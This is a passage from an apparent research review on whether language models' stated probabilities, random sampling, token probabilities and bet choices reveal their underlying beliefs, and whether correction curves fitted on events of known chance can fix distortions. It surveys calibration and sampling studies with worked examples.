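An earlier study suggests a shape that a reporting distortion could take. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about weather and political events in 2025, for example the probability of a cold day in England. These events have no known chances, so the study tested whether the answers fitted together. For any two events A and B,

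P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The models' answers broke this rule and others in the same pattern as people's answers do. Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment in which a person draws N mental samples from an underlying belief θ and blends them with a prior centred on one half. If β is the strength of the prior, the average report is

r = (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β).

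With N = 5 and β = 1, a belief of 90% leads to an average report of 79%, as in the opening example. A negation check would not detect this distortion, but the three-term rule would, because its left-hand side would average β/(N + 2β), or 1/7, instead of zero.

If the Bayesian Sampler were right, a researcher could measure the shrinkage and undo it without testing the model on dice rolls or other events of known chance. That is a big assumption, because a rival theory, in which noise corrupts the samples, predicts the same pattern. Researchers could not tell the two theories apart from the models' answers. The larger models in each family also showed less shrinkage, and all four models are now several generations old.

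### Newer models mostly calculate

Even models of that period handled simple chance questions well. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on classic psychology questions, including one on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered that question 100 times and gave the rational answer every time.

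The rational answer for a fair coin is 50%, but a model that shrinks every report toward the middle would also write 50%, so a correct answer is compatible with many correction curves. An item on base rates, which also asks for a probability, separated the models better. It tests whether a model considers how common something is in the population as well as the evidence about a particular case. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B always answered this item rationally, and Claude 3 Opus never did.

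In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave harder problems to eight more recent models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1. They ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning, and asked every question four times. On 50 standard exercises from an Italian university textbook, average accuracy was 0.96, and nine of the sixteen configurations scored above 0.99. On 20 counterintuitive problems, average accuracy was 0.59, and the best configuration, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 0.84. Reasoning changed accuracy little on the standard exercises but substantially on the counterintuitive problems, where it helped every model except Mistral Large 3.

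Some of the success came from recognising familiar puzzles. The models were almost perfect on most well-known paradoxes, but accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when Avena and colleagues disguised the same structure in a new story. (The drop may understate the effect, since the stronger models sometimes recognised the original anyway.)

Recognizing a familiar problem can also mislead a model. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle about three doors, the contestant famously should switch doors. Avena and colleagues changed the prize. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, and the contestant wants a particular "golden" sheep, which the host can't tell from the ordinary one. The contestant picks a door, and the host opens another door with a sheep behind it, which turns out to be the ordinary one. This always happens if the contestant's door hides the golden sheep, happens half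 the time if it hides the car, and never happens if it hides the ordinary sheep. The chance that the contestant already has the golden sheep is therefore 1/(1 + ½ + 0), or two thirds, so the right choice is to stay, but several models answered "switch".

Misleading hints also lowered accuracy. Adding a wrong number to the prompt lowered it by 11% relative to the original score, and adding a wrong number with an invented justification lowered it by 7%. The largest drop, 34%, came from a wrong answer that another model had produced. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly prevent these drops. This is a problem for a correction curve because a model can report different probabilities for the same chance depending on what else is in the prompt.

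Later models do better still on plain calculations. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One type of problem describes reports from several news sources and each source's track record. The model has to give the probability that a claim is true and, in separate conversations, the probabilities needed to calculate it. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 that a source is careful, 0.9 that the claim is true if the source is careful, and 0.5 that the claim is true if the source is careless. Its direct answer should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

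When a synthetic problem stated every number, all seven models solved it essentially exactly. Potash gave six of them only 15 such problems each because there was so little error to measure. The errors grew when problems used words such as "usually" in place of numbers, or linked several claims together. Over 90 problems, most of them of these harder types, the average error ranged from 0.34 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For a chance near 50%, that is about 8 and 17 percentage points. Part of this error comes from the wording, since a model can't tell from "usually" whether the underlying figure is 80% or 90%.

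Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answers still disagreed with the models' own component probabilities by 0.27 to 0.35 in log-odds after allowing for this variation. The disagreement mostly varied from problem to problem, and adding one constant to every answer would have removed at most a sixth of its mean square. This counts against a single shared offset, but it doesn't rule out a curve that compresses reports toward 50%, because such a curve would push high and low answers in opposite directions.

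Newer models can still state probabilities that don't add up to one when they answer without reasoning. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) switched off reasoning in Qwen3.8-27B and asked for the probabilities that a label did and did not apply to a short text. The sum of the two differed from one by 0.12 on average, close to Gemma's figure for dice. These are judgments about text, not known chances, and the result depends on the model. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-5 was almost perfect on this test.

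### Why good arithmetic makes the curve useless

A model that states every known chance correctly has the curve f(c) = c, which leaves its 79% forecast for the parliamentary bill unchanged. That forecast could still be distorted, because the result shows only that the model can copy a number it has just calculated into its answer, and it has no such number to copy when it forecasts the bill.

A model that calculates badly does produce a curve that differs from the straight line, but using it could be worse than using none. *The Fruit Market*, from *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), is a good example. A basket holds 54 red apples and 6 green ones. A blindfolded man who can tell the colours apart by touch with 85% accuracy picks an apple at random and says that it is green. The chance that he is right is

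(0.85 × 0.1)/(0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9) = 17/44,

or about 39%. The tempting answer is 85%, which ignores how rare green apples are.

Suppose a model reports 85% because it left the apples out of its count. A researcher who fitted a curve to questions like this one would conclude that a report of 85% means a chance of 39%. If the model later gave a bill an 85% chance of passing, the researcher would lower that to 39% because of the counting error.

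### Telling the two errors apart

A reporting distortion should affect equal probabilities equally, because it depends only on the probability the model has arrived at, whereas an arithmetic error depends on the calculation. To tell the two apart, the researcher can ask about the same chance in a form that needs almost no calculation, such as a draw from an urn with 17 green balls out of 44. Changing the basket to 30 red and 30 green apples, which makes the true chance 85%, also helps.

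The table shows the probabilities two invented models would write. One leaves the mix of apples out of its calculation but reports the result unchanged. The other calculates correctly and then compresses its reports using the Bayesian Sampler formula with N = 5 and β = 1.

| Question | True chance | Ignores the mix of apples | Calculates correctly, then compresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket with 6 green apples out of 60 | 39% | 85% | 42% |
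| Urn with 17 green balls out of 44 | 39% | 39% | 42% |
| Basket with 30 green apples out of 60 | 85% | 85% | 75% |
| Urn with 85 green balls out of 100 | 85% | 85% | 75% |

The compressing model reports the same probability whenever the chance is the same, so a single curve maps chances to reports, and inverting that curve recovers the true chances. The model that ignores the mix reports 85% and 39% for two questions with the same chance. Its reports depend on something besides the chance, so it has no correction curve.

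If the model shows its working, the researcher can also split the error directly. Let c be the true chance, b the probability at which the working arrives, and r the final report. Then

r − c = (r − b) + (b − c).

The first bracket is reporting distortion and the second is belief error, which here comes from arithmetic. If the working ends at 85% and the model writes 85%, the reporting distortion is zero and the whole 46-point error comes from arithmetic. If the working ends at 39% and the model writes 42%, the arithmetic is correct and the reporting distortion is three points. This assumes that the written working leads to the answer, which a researcher would have to check.

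*Same Answer, Different Future* provides some evidence on both tests. Qwen3-8B read a record of 64 coin tosses and estimated how many of the next 100 would be heads. A correct estimate is about 48 tosses higher for a record with 75% heads than for one with 25%. The model's estimate was only about 10 higher when it answered directly, but 48 higher when it first counted the heads in writing. It also followed the record far better when the prompt stated the counts. Its direct estimates looked severely compressed toward the middle because it lacked the count, but it could report the proportion once it had the count.

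The study found that larger models' reasoned answers follow the written count even when the count is wrong. So for questions like these, b and r are almost equal, and nearly all the remaining error is arithmetic.

### Distortions that remain

A model could calculate a probability correctly and still distort it when reporting it. Dixon points out that a printed probability may reflect rounding or habits of following instructions. A model that works out 38.6% and writes 40% has slightly distorted its report. If it rounded to the nearest ten, it would report 40% for every chance between 35% and 45%. This would create flat stretches like the one around 50% in people's reports, though much shorter.

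The stated number nevertheless seems to contain most of the information in a capable model's belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers the belief that best explains a model's many different responses about the same case. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but it was a much poorer summary for weak models.

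The stated probabilities could still be distorted despite this finding. If a model always writes 79% when it acts on 90%, a reader who knows the curve relating the two can recover the 90%. Stated probabilities from strong models may therefore be well suited to correction, even though ordinary dice questions can't be used to measure the curve. Measuring it would require reference events whose chance the model can't simply calculate, or another kind of report, such as token probabilities or simulated coin flips.

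## Do a model's coin flips and token probabilities reveal what it believes?

A model's coin flips are poor evidence of what it believes about the coin. Many models write that a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, then produce heads nearly every time they are asked to flip one. Token probabilities are similarly poor evidence on chance questions, although on factual questions they carry some information about whether an answer is right.

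Strong models state dice probabilities too accurately to give a useful correction curve. Their sampling frequencies and token probabilities are inaccurate, so there is an error to measure. But that error is useful only if it also affects the model's reports about unknown events.

### Stating a chance and drawing from it

When a user asks for the chance of heads, a good model puts nearly all its token probability on "50%", the one right answer. To simulate a fair toss, the model has to put half its token probability on "heads" and half on "tails", and software then picks one at random in those proportions. Either result is acceptable, so training that rewards good individual answers gives the model no reason to split the probability evenly.

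Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of miscalibration in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. In probabilistic miscalibration, a model's samples don't match the distribution in the prompt. In semantic miscalibration, its confidence doesn't match how often it is correct. A model can have both, but each needs its own test.

*Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024) reported that models could understand probabilities but struggled to sample from them, even with some help from coding tools. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked six models to flip a fair coin. At the ordinary sampling setting, GPT-4 gave heads 89% of the time and GPT-3.5 90%, while Gemma and two Llama models never gave tails. People show a milder form of this bias, with about 80% starting with heads when they imagine a series of tosses.

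These models are several generations old, but *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) found the same thing in GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model. The study used ten scenarios, including a coin, a die, a roulette wheel and a deck of cards. Each scenario had a plain version and one that added wording such as "fair" or "uniformly at random", and each model answered each version five times. Every coin landed heads and every die showed a 4. Both models could describe the correct distributions in conversation.

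Adding "fair" made little difference to the coin. GPT-4.1's token probability for heads went from almost exactly 1 to 0.999. For the die, its token probability fell from 0.96 to 0.92, still far from one sixth, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.3 to 0.59. (The 0.3 is odd. If DeepSeek had drawn each roll independently with that probability, five 4s in a row would have had a chance of well under 1%, so the recorded figure may not describe how the model arrived at its answers.)

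Users can make a model's output more random by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the token probabilities before the software picks a token. With two options, a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T. GPT-4.1's 0.999 probability of heads has log-odds of 6.9, so a temperature of 2 would reduce them to 3.45 and still produce 97% heads. Much higher temperatures produce irrelevant words. Van Koevering and Kleinberg stopped at 1.5 because answers beyond that contained too much random text to identify a coin flip.

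### Marbles, trees and intervals

The marble example from the Kensho study, in which GPT-4o put 99.7% on red for 99 red and 98 blue marbles, comes from a much larger set of tests. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, built three datasets in which the prompt contains the numbers that fix the chance:

- 165,000 marble prompts, for example about a bag with 17 red and 99 blue marbles, which stop just before the colour of the marble that someone pulls out.
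- 33,600 word problems, such as one in which lightning strikes a tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars, and the next word should be the species.
- 4,500 prompts that ask for a whole number drawn uniformly from an interval, such as from 2 up to but not including 5.

The researchers tested twelve instruction-tuned models, which they told to match the numbers in the prompt. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. With two options, their version works out as

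d = √((π₁ − p₁)² + (π₂ − p₂)²),

where p₁ and p₂ are the true chances and π₁ and π₂ are the model's token probabilities. For a bag with 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of another, the chances are 34% and 66%. A model that puts everything on the more common colour has a distance of √(0.34² + 0.34²), or 0.48. If a model gives no probability to other words, dividing d by √2 gives its error on each colour.

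The table compares two of the models with three simple rules on the marble prompts. GPT-3.5 had the lowest distance of the twelve models.

| Source of the probabilities | Average distance | Error per colour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on the more common colour | 0.47 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 21 |
| Random probabilities between about 27% and 73% | 0.27 | 19 |
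| 70% on the more common colour | 0.15 | 11 |

The best rule beats every model, even though it ignores how uneven the bag is. On the word problems, no model beat even the rule that puts 100% on the more common option. The GPT models did badly there partly because they put a good deal of probability on words other than the two options.

The GPT models mostly put their probability on the more common colour, so the correction curve is shaped like a step, with reports near 0% for chances below one half and near 100% for chances above it. Inverting such a curve recovers only which colour is more common.

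Other errors depend on details unrelated to the chance. When purple came first in the prompt and white second, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, including those with more white marbles. When white came first, it tended to favour the colour with more marbles. Llama-3.1-8B often favoured whichever colour came second. A model's performance also depended on how common the two numbers are in ordinary text.

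A researcher might try to cancel the order effect by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results. This works if the order only shifts the answer slightly in one direction. But if the model always picks the first colour, the average is 50% whatever the bag contains, and the curve is flat.

Instruction tuning seems to cause much of the concentration. Lovering and colleagues compared eight open models before and after tuning, using entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. After tuning, the entropy was about half what the true chances required. The untuned models were hard to use because they put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours in the marble prompts.

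### One draw at a time, or a thousand together

Researchers can also count a model's answers instead of reading its token probabilities. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) did this with eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They tested 15 distributions, ranging from a biased coin to heavy-tailed ones such as the Cauchy. They collected 1,000 draws in a single response (batch generation) and another 1,000 from separate conversations, with one draw in each (independent requests).

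The researchers then tested statistically whether the draws could have come from the right distribution. When the draws were made in batches, the median model passed for one of 15 distributions and the best model passed for six. When they were made in independent requests, ten of the eleven models passed for none, and the other passed only for the biased coin.

That coin should give a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise. With independent requests, seven of the models had errors of about 0.3, which is what a model would get by answering 1 every time. In batches, no model's error was above 0.16.

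Batches do better because the model has its earlier answers in its context, so if it has produced too many 1s, it can write a few 0s. This is closer to stating a probability than to drawing from one, since the model can plan a list that is 70% ones just as it can write "70%". The list can have the right proportions without being random. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that in lists of coin flips most models switched between heads and tails about five times in every eight flips, where a fair coin averages 3.5. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that one batch of supposedly random digits from Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated every ten numbers.

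Batch frequencies would therefore probably have the same drawback as stated probabilities, since there is no error to correct when a model produces the right proportions. Independent requests produce plenty of error, but a model that answers 1 nearly every time for a 70% coin raises the same problem as the step-shaped marble curve.

### A missing skill or a wrong belief?

If a model gives heads 99% of the time, it may represent the right chance but lack the skill to sample from it, or it may treat the coin as heavily biased. Two experiments favor the first explanation.

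*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B could judge sets of coin tosses but could not reliably generate them. The model was shown sets of 100 tosses and asked whether each set came from a coin with a given chance of heads. When ordinary software had generated the tosses, the model nearly always rejected the wrong coins. When the model had generated the tosses itself, it often failed to match them to the coin it had been simulating, except when the chance was 0 or 1.

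In the second, Gu and colleagues gave models a random number between 0 and 1 and asked them to use it. One prompt supplied 0.639 and asked for a random choice among seven colours. Qwen3-32B divided the interval into seven equal parts, found that 0.639 was in the fifth, and answered purple, the fifth colour. With a fresh random number each time, Qwen3 models with at least four billion parameters produced digits that passed a test for uniformity. Those with at least eight billion also passed a test for a bell curve, which takes harder arithmetic. Qwen3 models failed badly when they had to draw without a supplied number.

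A model that divides the interval into equal parts is using equal probabilities in its working, so the right distribution must be available to it. It lacks a source of randomness. Gu and colleagues also asked models to make up their own starting number for a random number generator, and the bias came back because the models kept producing the same few numbers.

The missing skill matters even when a model is told exactly what to do. In another test, Gemini models had to guard four servers against an attacker who watches their habits, and were told to inspect each server with equal probability. A guard who does this stops a quarter of attacks. The models inspected one server so rarely that an attacker who noticed would succeed at least 96.6% of the time.

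Neither experiment shows that a model's beliefs about chance are always right. A small model can miscalculate the chance, as Gemma did with dice, and then its draws would reflect both that mistake and any error in drawing. But when the prompt states a coin's chance, a frequency of 99% is much better evidence about how the model draws than about what it believes.

Xiao and colleagues also measured something very close to a correction curve for sampling frequencies. They told four models the chance of drawing a 1, using every whole percentage from 0 to 100, and collected 100 separate draws at each. The average gap between the frequency of 1s and the stated chance was about 20 percentage points for all four models. For Llama-3.1, it was 25 points when the prompt gave only the chance of a 1 and 12 points when it gave the chance of a 1 and then of a 0. The best wording differed between models.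 A curve fitted under one wording could therefore be badly wrong under another.

### Borrowing randomness

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, verbalized rejection sampling, combines a fair coin from outside the model with the model's own judgment. For example, the aim might be a coin that gives heads with probability p = 0.7.

1. A computer program tosses a fair coin, so q, the chance of heads on each toss, is 0.5.
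2. The prompt describes the target coin and the fair coin, and gives the result of the toss.
3. The model reasons about whether to keep the result and answers T to accept or F to reject.
4. If the model rejects it, the program tosses again. The accepted results are the sample.

In ordinary rejection sampling, the probability of accepting a result is

A(heads) = p/(Mq) and A(tails) = (1 − p)/(M(1 − q)),

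where M is the larger of p/q and (1 − p)/(1 − q). Here M is 1.4, so the model should keep every head and 3/7 of the tails. Out of 100 tosses it would keep about 50 heads and 21 tails, and 50/71 is about 70%.

For Llama-3.1, this cut the average gap between frequency and chance from 20 points to 6. Across the four models, the gap fell by more than half in most cases.

This works even though deciding whether to keep a tail is itself a biased coin toss. The model makes that decision only for tails, and an error in it causes a smaller error in the final share of heads. If the model kept tails 63% of the time instead of 43%, a 20-point error, the share of heads would be 61% instead of 70%, a 9-point error.

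The wording of the prompt also helps. Xiao and colleagues tried a version without the outside coin, where the result was always 1 and only the model's decision could vary. The average gap was 12 points, smaller than when asking for a draw directly but larger than with the full method. When they also told the model how to calculate M correctly, the gap rose back to 18 points, so the benefit of the wording did not come from better arithmetic.

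When the target is a fair coin, M is 1 and the model should accept every toss, so all the randomness comes from the program. This makes the method useful for simulations but not for finding out what a model believes. The prompt has to contain the target probability, which nobody has for the parliamentary bill.

### Training a model to draw

Models can also learn this skill. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* describes calibration fine-tuning, which trains a model on prompts that ask for one random number from a named distribution. The researchers applied it to twelve models with between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters. They trained on 24 families of distributions and tested on another 12.

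The paper compared two training methods. The soft-target method calculates the correct probability of each possible next token. Suppose the numbers 10, 12 and 25 should appear with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and each digit is one token. The first token should then be "1" or "2" with equal probability. After a "1", the next should be "0" with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and "2" with probability 0.6. The model learns to match these probabilities for each token. The hard-target method draws many numbers from the distribution and trains the model to reproduce them, which takes about ten times as many training steps.

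Both methods cut the sampling error by a median factor of two to four, on the held-out families and on new settings of the training families. Some of the held-out families were very different from the training set. One had four separate peaks, while no training family had more than one peak inside its range. The improvement also held across four rewordings of the prompt.

Soft-target training also made most of the models better at other kinds of random choice. The researchers wrote 102 open-ended requests, such as for a random city, animal or food, and collected 100 answers to each. The share of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49% for Qwen3-14B and from 6% to 40% for Gemma-3-27B. It rose significantly for eight of the twelve models but fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models.

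The main drawback was in arithmetic, where scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell substantially. The researchers suggest that training on short answers without any working may have made the models reason less.

All of these gains are in random generation. In the study, "calibration" means matching a target distribution, and the models were not tested on whether they became better at judging how likely their factual answers were to be right. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, barely changed, but those scores measure the models' answers, not their confidence in them.

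Even so, the training is further evidence that the original model lacked a skill. The soft-target method took only 189 training steps, all on prompts about numbers. A curve fitted to the original model's draws would be wrong for the retrained model, even though none of the training was about parliaments or elections.

### Token probabilities on factual questions

The case against token probabilities so far rests on questions that ask for a random draw. A question such as "Which gas do plants absorb?" has a right answer, so the model doesn't need to spread its probability over several acceptable words, and its token probability might reflect how sure it is.

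In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave 14 chat models five sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded the token probability of the letter each model chose. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest.

The token probabilities still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, scored about 86%, and the weakest, Falcon 7B, scored 52%. These models are old, but the AUROC rose strongly with accuracy across the 14 models, so newer ones may well do better.

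A correction curve could in principle repair this kind of overconfidence. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model that always assigns probability 0.9 to its correct answers and 0.8 to its wrong ones. Anyone who knows this pattern can tell which answers are right.

A curve fitted to dice or marbles would still have to be the right one for facts. It might be, because later training seems to distort both kinds of token probability. Gu and colleagues asked two models for a random digit before and after this training. The base models put between 5% and 14% on each digit, not far from the correct 10%, while the trained versions put about two thirds of their probability on a single digit. Nakkiran and colleagues found that later training also spoils the calibration of base models' factual answers, using sampling-based confidence. If training sharpened all token probabilities in the same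 way, the curve might undo the sharpening for facts.

As a rough calculation, suppose training multiplies every log-odds by the same constant. In GPT-4o's marble example, the true chance of 99/197 has log-odds of about 0.01 and the token probability of 99.7% has log-odds of about 5.8, so the constant would be around 570. Dividing by it would turn a 90% token probability on a factual answer into 50.1%. But GPT-4 Turbo, which did slightly worse than GPT-4o on the marbles, answered 87% of Plaut and colleagues' questions correctly, so a correction that put its confidence near 50% would be far too severe.

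One prompt is a weak basis for estimating a constant, and a curve fitted to many marble questions would look different. That curve would still have to account for the step shape and the effects of word order, neither of which measures how sure a model is about a fact. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that a model can predict token frequencies perfectly and still give a high probability to a false statement, because false statements are often plausible continuations of a text.

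Sampling frequencies are a worse guide to a model's beliefs than token probabilities. A model that answers 1 nearly every time for a 70% coin might also write "passes" nearly every time if asked to simulate the vote on the bill in 1,000 separate conversations, whether it thought the bill had a 60% or a 95% chance. Token probabilities are more promising for questions with a right answer, but ordinary recalibration can supply the curve for those questions without using events of known chance.

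## Can a model's choices between bets replace its stated probabilities?

Choices between bets can't yet replace a model's stated probabilities. Strong models mostly bet in line with the probabilities they state, so their bets add little information, while weaker models' bets depend heavily on the wording. Bets are still attractive because matching an event to a known chance, as decision analysts did with a wheel, needs no correction curve.

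### Finding the switching point

To match a model on the parliamentary bill, a researcher offers it a choice between $100 if the bill passes and $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, where p is the share of red balls in the urn. The researcher repeats the offer many times at several values of p and counts how often the model picks the urn. The switching point is the value of p at which the model would pick the urn half the time.

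Suppose the researcher asks 256 times at each value. An invented model picks the urn 96 times when p is 65% and 176 times when p is 75%. Half of 256 is 128, so a straight line between the two points gives

65 + 10 × (128 − 96)/(176 − 96) = 69%.

This works because the model's choices are noisy. If it had picked the urn 0 times at 65% and 256 times at 75%, the formula would give 70%, but the real switching point could be anywhere between 65% and 75%, so the researcher would have to try more values of p.

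Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, which using token probabilities can reduce. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) prove that the token probabilities at the point where a model names its choice average out to the same shares as repeated choices, provided the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In their experiment with simulated shoppers, using token probabilities took up to 20 times less computation. They call these probabilities "model belief", but a 0.95 probability of picking the urn shows only that p is well above the switching point, not that the model is 95% confident about the bill.

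Matching also avoids one problem with token probabilities, which is that they are often too extreme. Suppose the log-odds of picking the urn are

k × (log-odds of p − log-odds of B) + a,

where B is the model's belief about the bill, k measures how sharply it responds to the odds, and a is a fixed leaning toward the urn. If a is zero, the switching point is B, however large k is. Training that sharpened every choice would leave it unchanged.

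A leaning, such as favouring whichever bet comes first, moves the switching point. With B at 69%, a at 0.5 and k at 2, the switching point falls to 63%. If the model responds more sharply to the odds, with k at 10, it falls only to 68%, so the reading is more reliable.

### Fourteen phrases and a $100 prize

The closest published example appears to be an experiment in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Models chose between option K, a p% chance of winning $100, and option U, the same prize with the odds given in words, such as "likely to win $100". The researchers tried 14 phrases and ten values of p, from 5% to 95%, and asked each question 256 times. Five open models had to answer without reasoning. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash could reason but were not allowed to calculate expected values.

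Option U did not refer to an actual event, so the switching points measure the probability a model attaches to a phrase, not its beliefs about the world. The table lists some of these points as rounded percentages, beside the values people assigned to the same phrases in earlier research.

| Phrase | People | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
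| Almost certain | 95 | 97 | 83 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Very likely | 90 | 63 | 67 | 83 | 68 | 52 |
| Likely | 80 | 58 | 5 | 65 | 50 | 46 |
| Possible | 60 | 52 | 5 | 55 | 4 | 4 |
| Uncertain | 50 | 48 | 36 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Unlikely | 25 | 38 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Very unlikely | 10 | 29 | 18 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The models rank the phrases in a broadly similar order, as Wang and colleagues emphasise, although Qwen2.5-7B puts "likely" below "very unlikely". The values differ widely, with "possible" ranging from 4% to 55%.

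The lowest chance offered was 5%, so a value of 3% can't come from interpolating between two tested chances. It presumably rests on the assumption that no model would choose a 0% chance. Under that assumption, GPT-5-Mini's 4.2% for "uncertain" means that the model chose a 5% chance of $100 over being "uncertain to win $100" about 60% of the time.

GPT-5-Mini may treat "uncertain" as almost hopeless, or it may avoid bets that don't come with a number. Its choices on opposite phrases are some evidence for the second explanation. If "very likely" means 68%, "very unlikely" should mean roughly 32%, but GPT-5-Mini switches at 3%. In all seven models, the switching points for "likely", "very likely" and "highly likely" also sum to less than 100% when each is added to that of its opposite, with totals from 25% to 98%. For people, the totals are 100% or 105%.

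A dislike of vague odds, a bias toward the letter K, and a habit of reading "unlikely" as very bad odds would each produce this pattern, and the experiment can't separate them.

Wang and colleagues chose the 14 phrases after trying longer ones. With the longer phrases, Qwen2.5-7B preferred a 15% chance of $100 to "It's extremely certain to win $100". With another phrase, its probability of choosing the numerical bet crossed 50% several times as p rose, so there was no single switching point. The awkward grammar may partly explain these results, but a researcher who matches real events would also have to describe them in words, and the wording could affect the model's choices.

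If a phrase and its matched chance were interchangeable, swapping them should not affect the model's other choices. Wang and colleagues tested this on 35 choices between gambles and summarised each model's choices using prospect theory, a standard account of how people take risks. For Qwen2.5-32B, the weight on losses relative to gains rose from 1.2 to 2.0 when phrases replaced the numbers in the riskier gamble. However, the swap was rough because no phrase matched 10% for this model. The researchers instead used "somewhat likely", which the model had matched to 46%, and then rescaled the probabilities in each gamble to sum to one.

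### Do a model's decisions follow its reports?

Researchers can compare a model's stated probabilities with its decisions without assuming that the model values money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did so in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using four medical settings: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They described a patient and asked the model for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation about the same patient, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The study covered GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with 200 patients per setting.

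Their first test checks whether the model's decision carries information about the patient that its reported probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, of whom 18 (45%) have it, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 12 (20%) have it. The 30% report is well calibrated, but the decisions must reflect information that it leaves out, because the disease is more common among the patients the model diagnosed.

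All 16 combinations of model and setting failed this test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the report alone, then from the report and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other three models. Some combinations had larger reductions, such as 22% for DeepSeek on heart disease.

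This is a good reason to collect decisions as well as reports. The models still failed after Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the reports, which is to be expected because a correction curve changes every 30% report to the same value.

Some of the missing information may be noise from asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* had two models reason about a case several times, then collected several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model may therefore reach one view of a patient when it reports a probability and another when it decides, and each would add information to the other.

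The second test is whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. With two possible decisions, this would mean diagnosing the condition more often at higher probabilities. With three, the researchers sorted the reports into five groups from lowest to highest and looked for any set of values for the three decisions that would make the average value rise from each group to the next. Nine of the 16 combinations showed a clear rise at every step where the decisions changed. Six were compatible with a flat stretch, and one, Llama on fever, moved in the wrong direction.

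Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that anyone can test from reports and decisions without assuming what the model values. If both hold, some nearly rational agent could hold the reported beliefs and make the same decisions. But a model that writes 79% whenever it acts on 90%, with a similar shift at every other level, would pass both tests, because its reports still rise with its beliefs and contain the same information. Matching could detect this distortion because the urn provides a scale of known chances, but it requires assumptions about the prize.

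Agreement between a model's reports and its decisions doesn't make either accurate. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered questions, reported their confidence, and then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their confidence tracked that decision more closely than it tracked whether the answer was right.

### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

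Odds can supply a scale too. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* includes bets that gain r points if an event occurs and lose one point if it doesn't. For someone who cares only about the average score, the bet is worth taking when

rp − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/(r + 1).

At 4 to 1, for example, the model should bet on anything above 20%. The researchers also put the same decision in two other ways, by stating the 20% threshold directly or by making a missed event four times as costly as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act if the prompt described a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model the paper shows, GPT-5.6 Terra. (The paper notes that aversion to risk could explain the effect. Matching with equal prizes would remove that explanation.)

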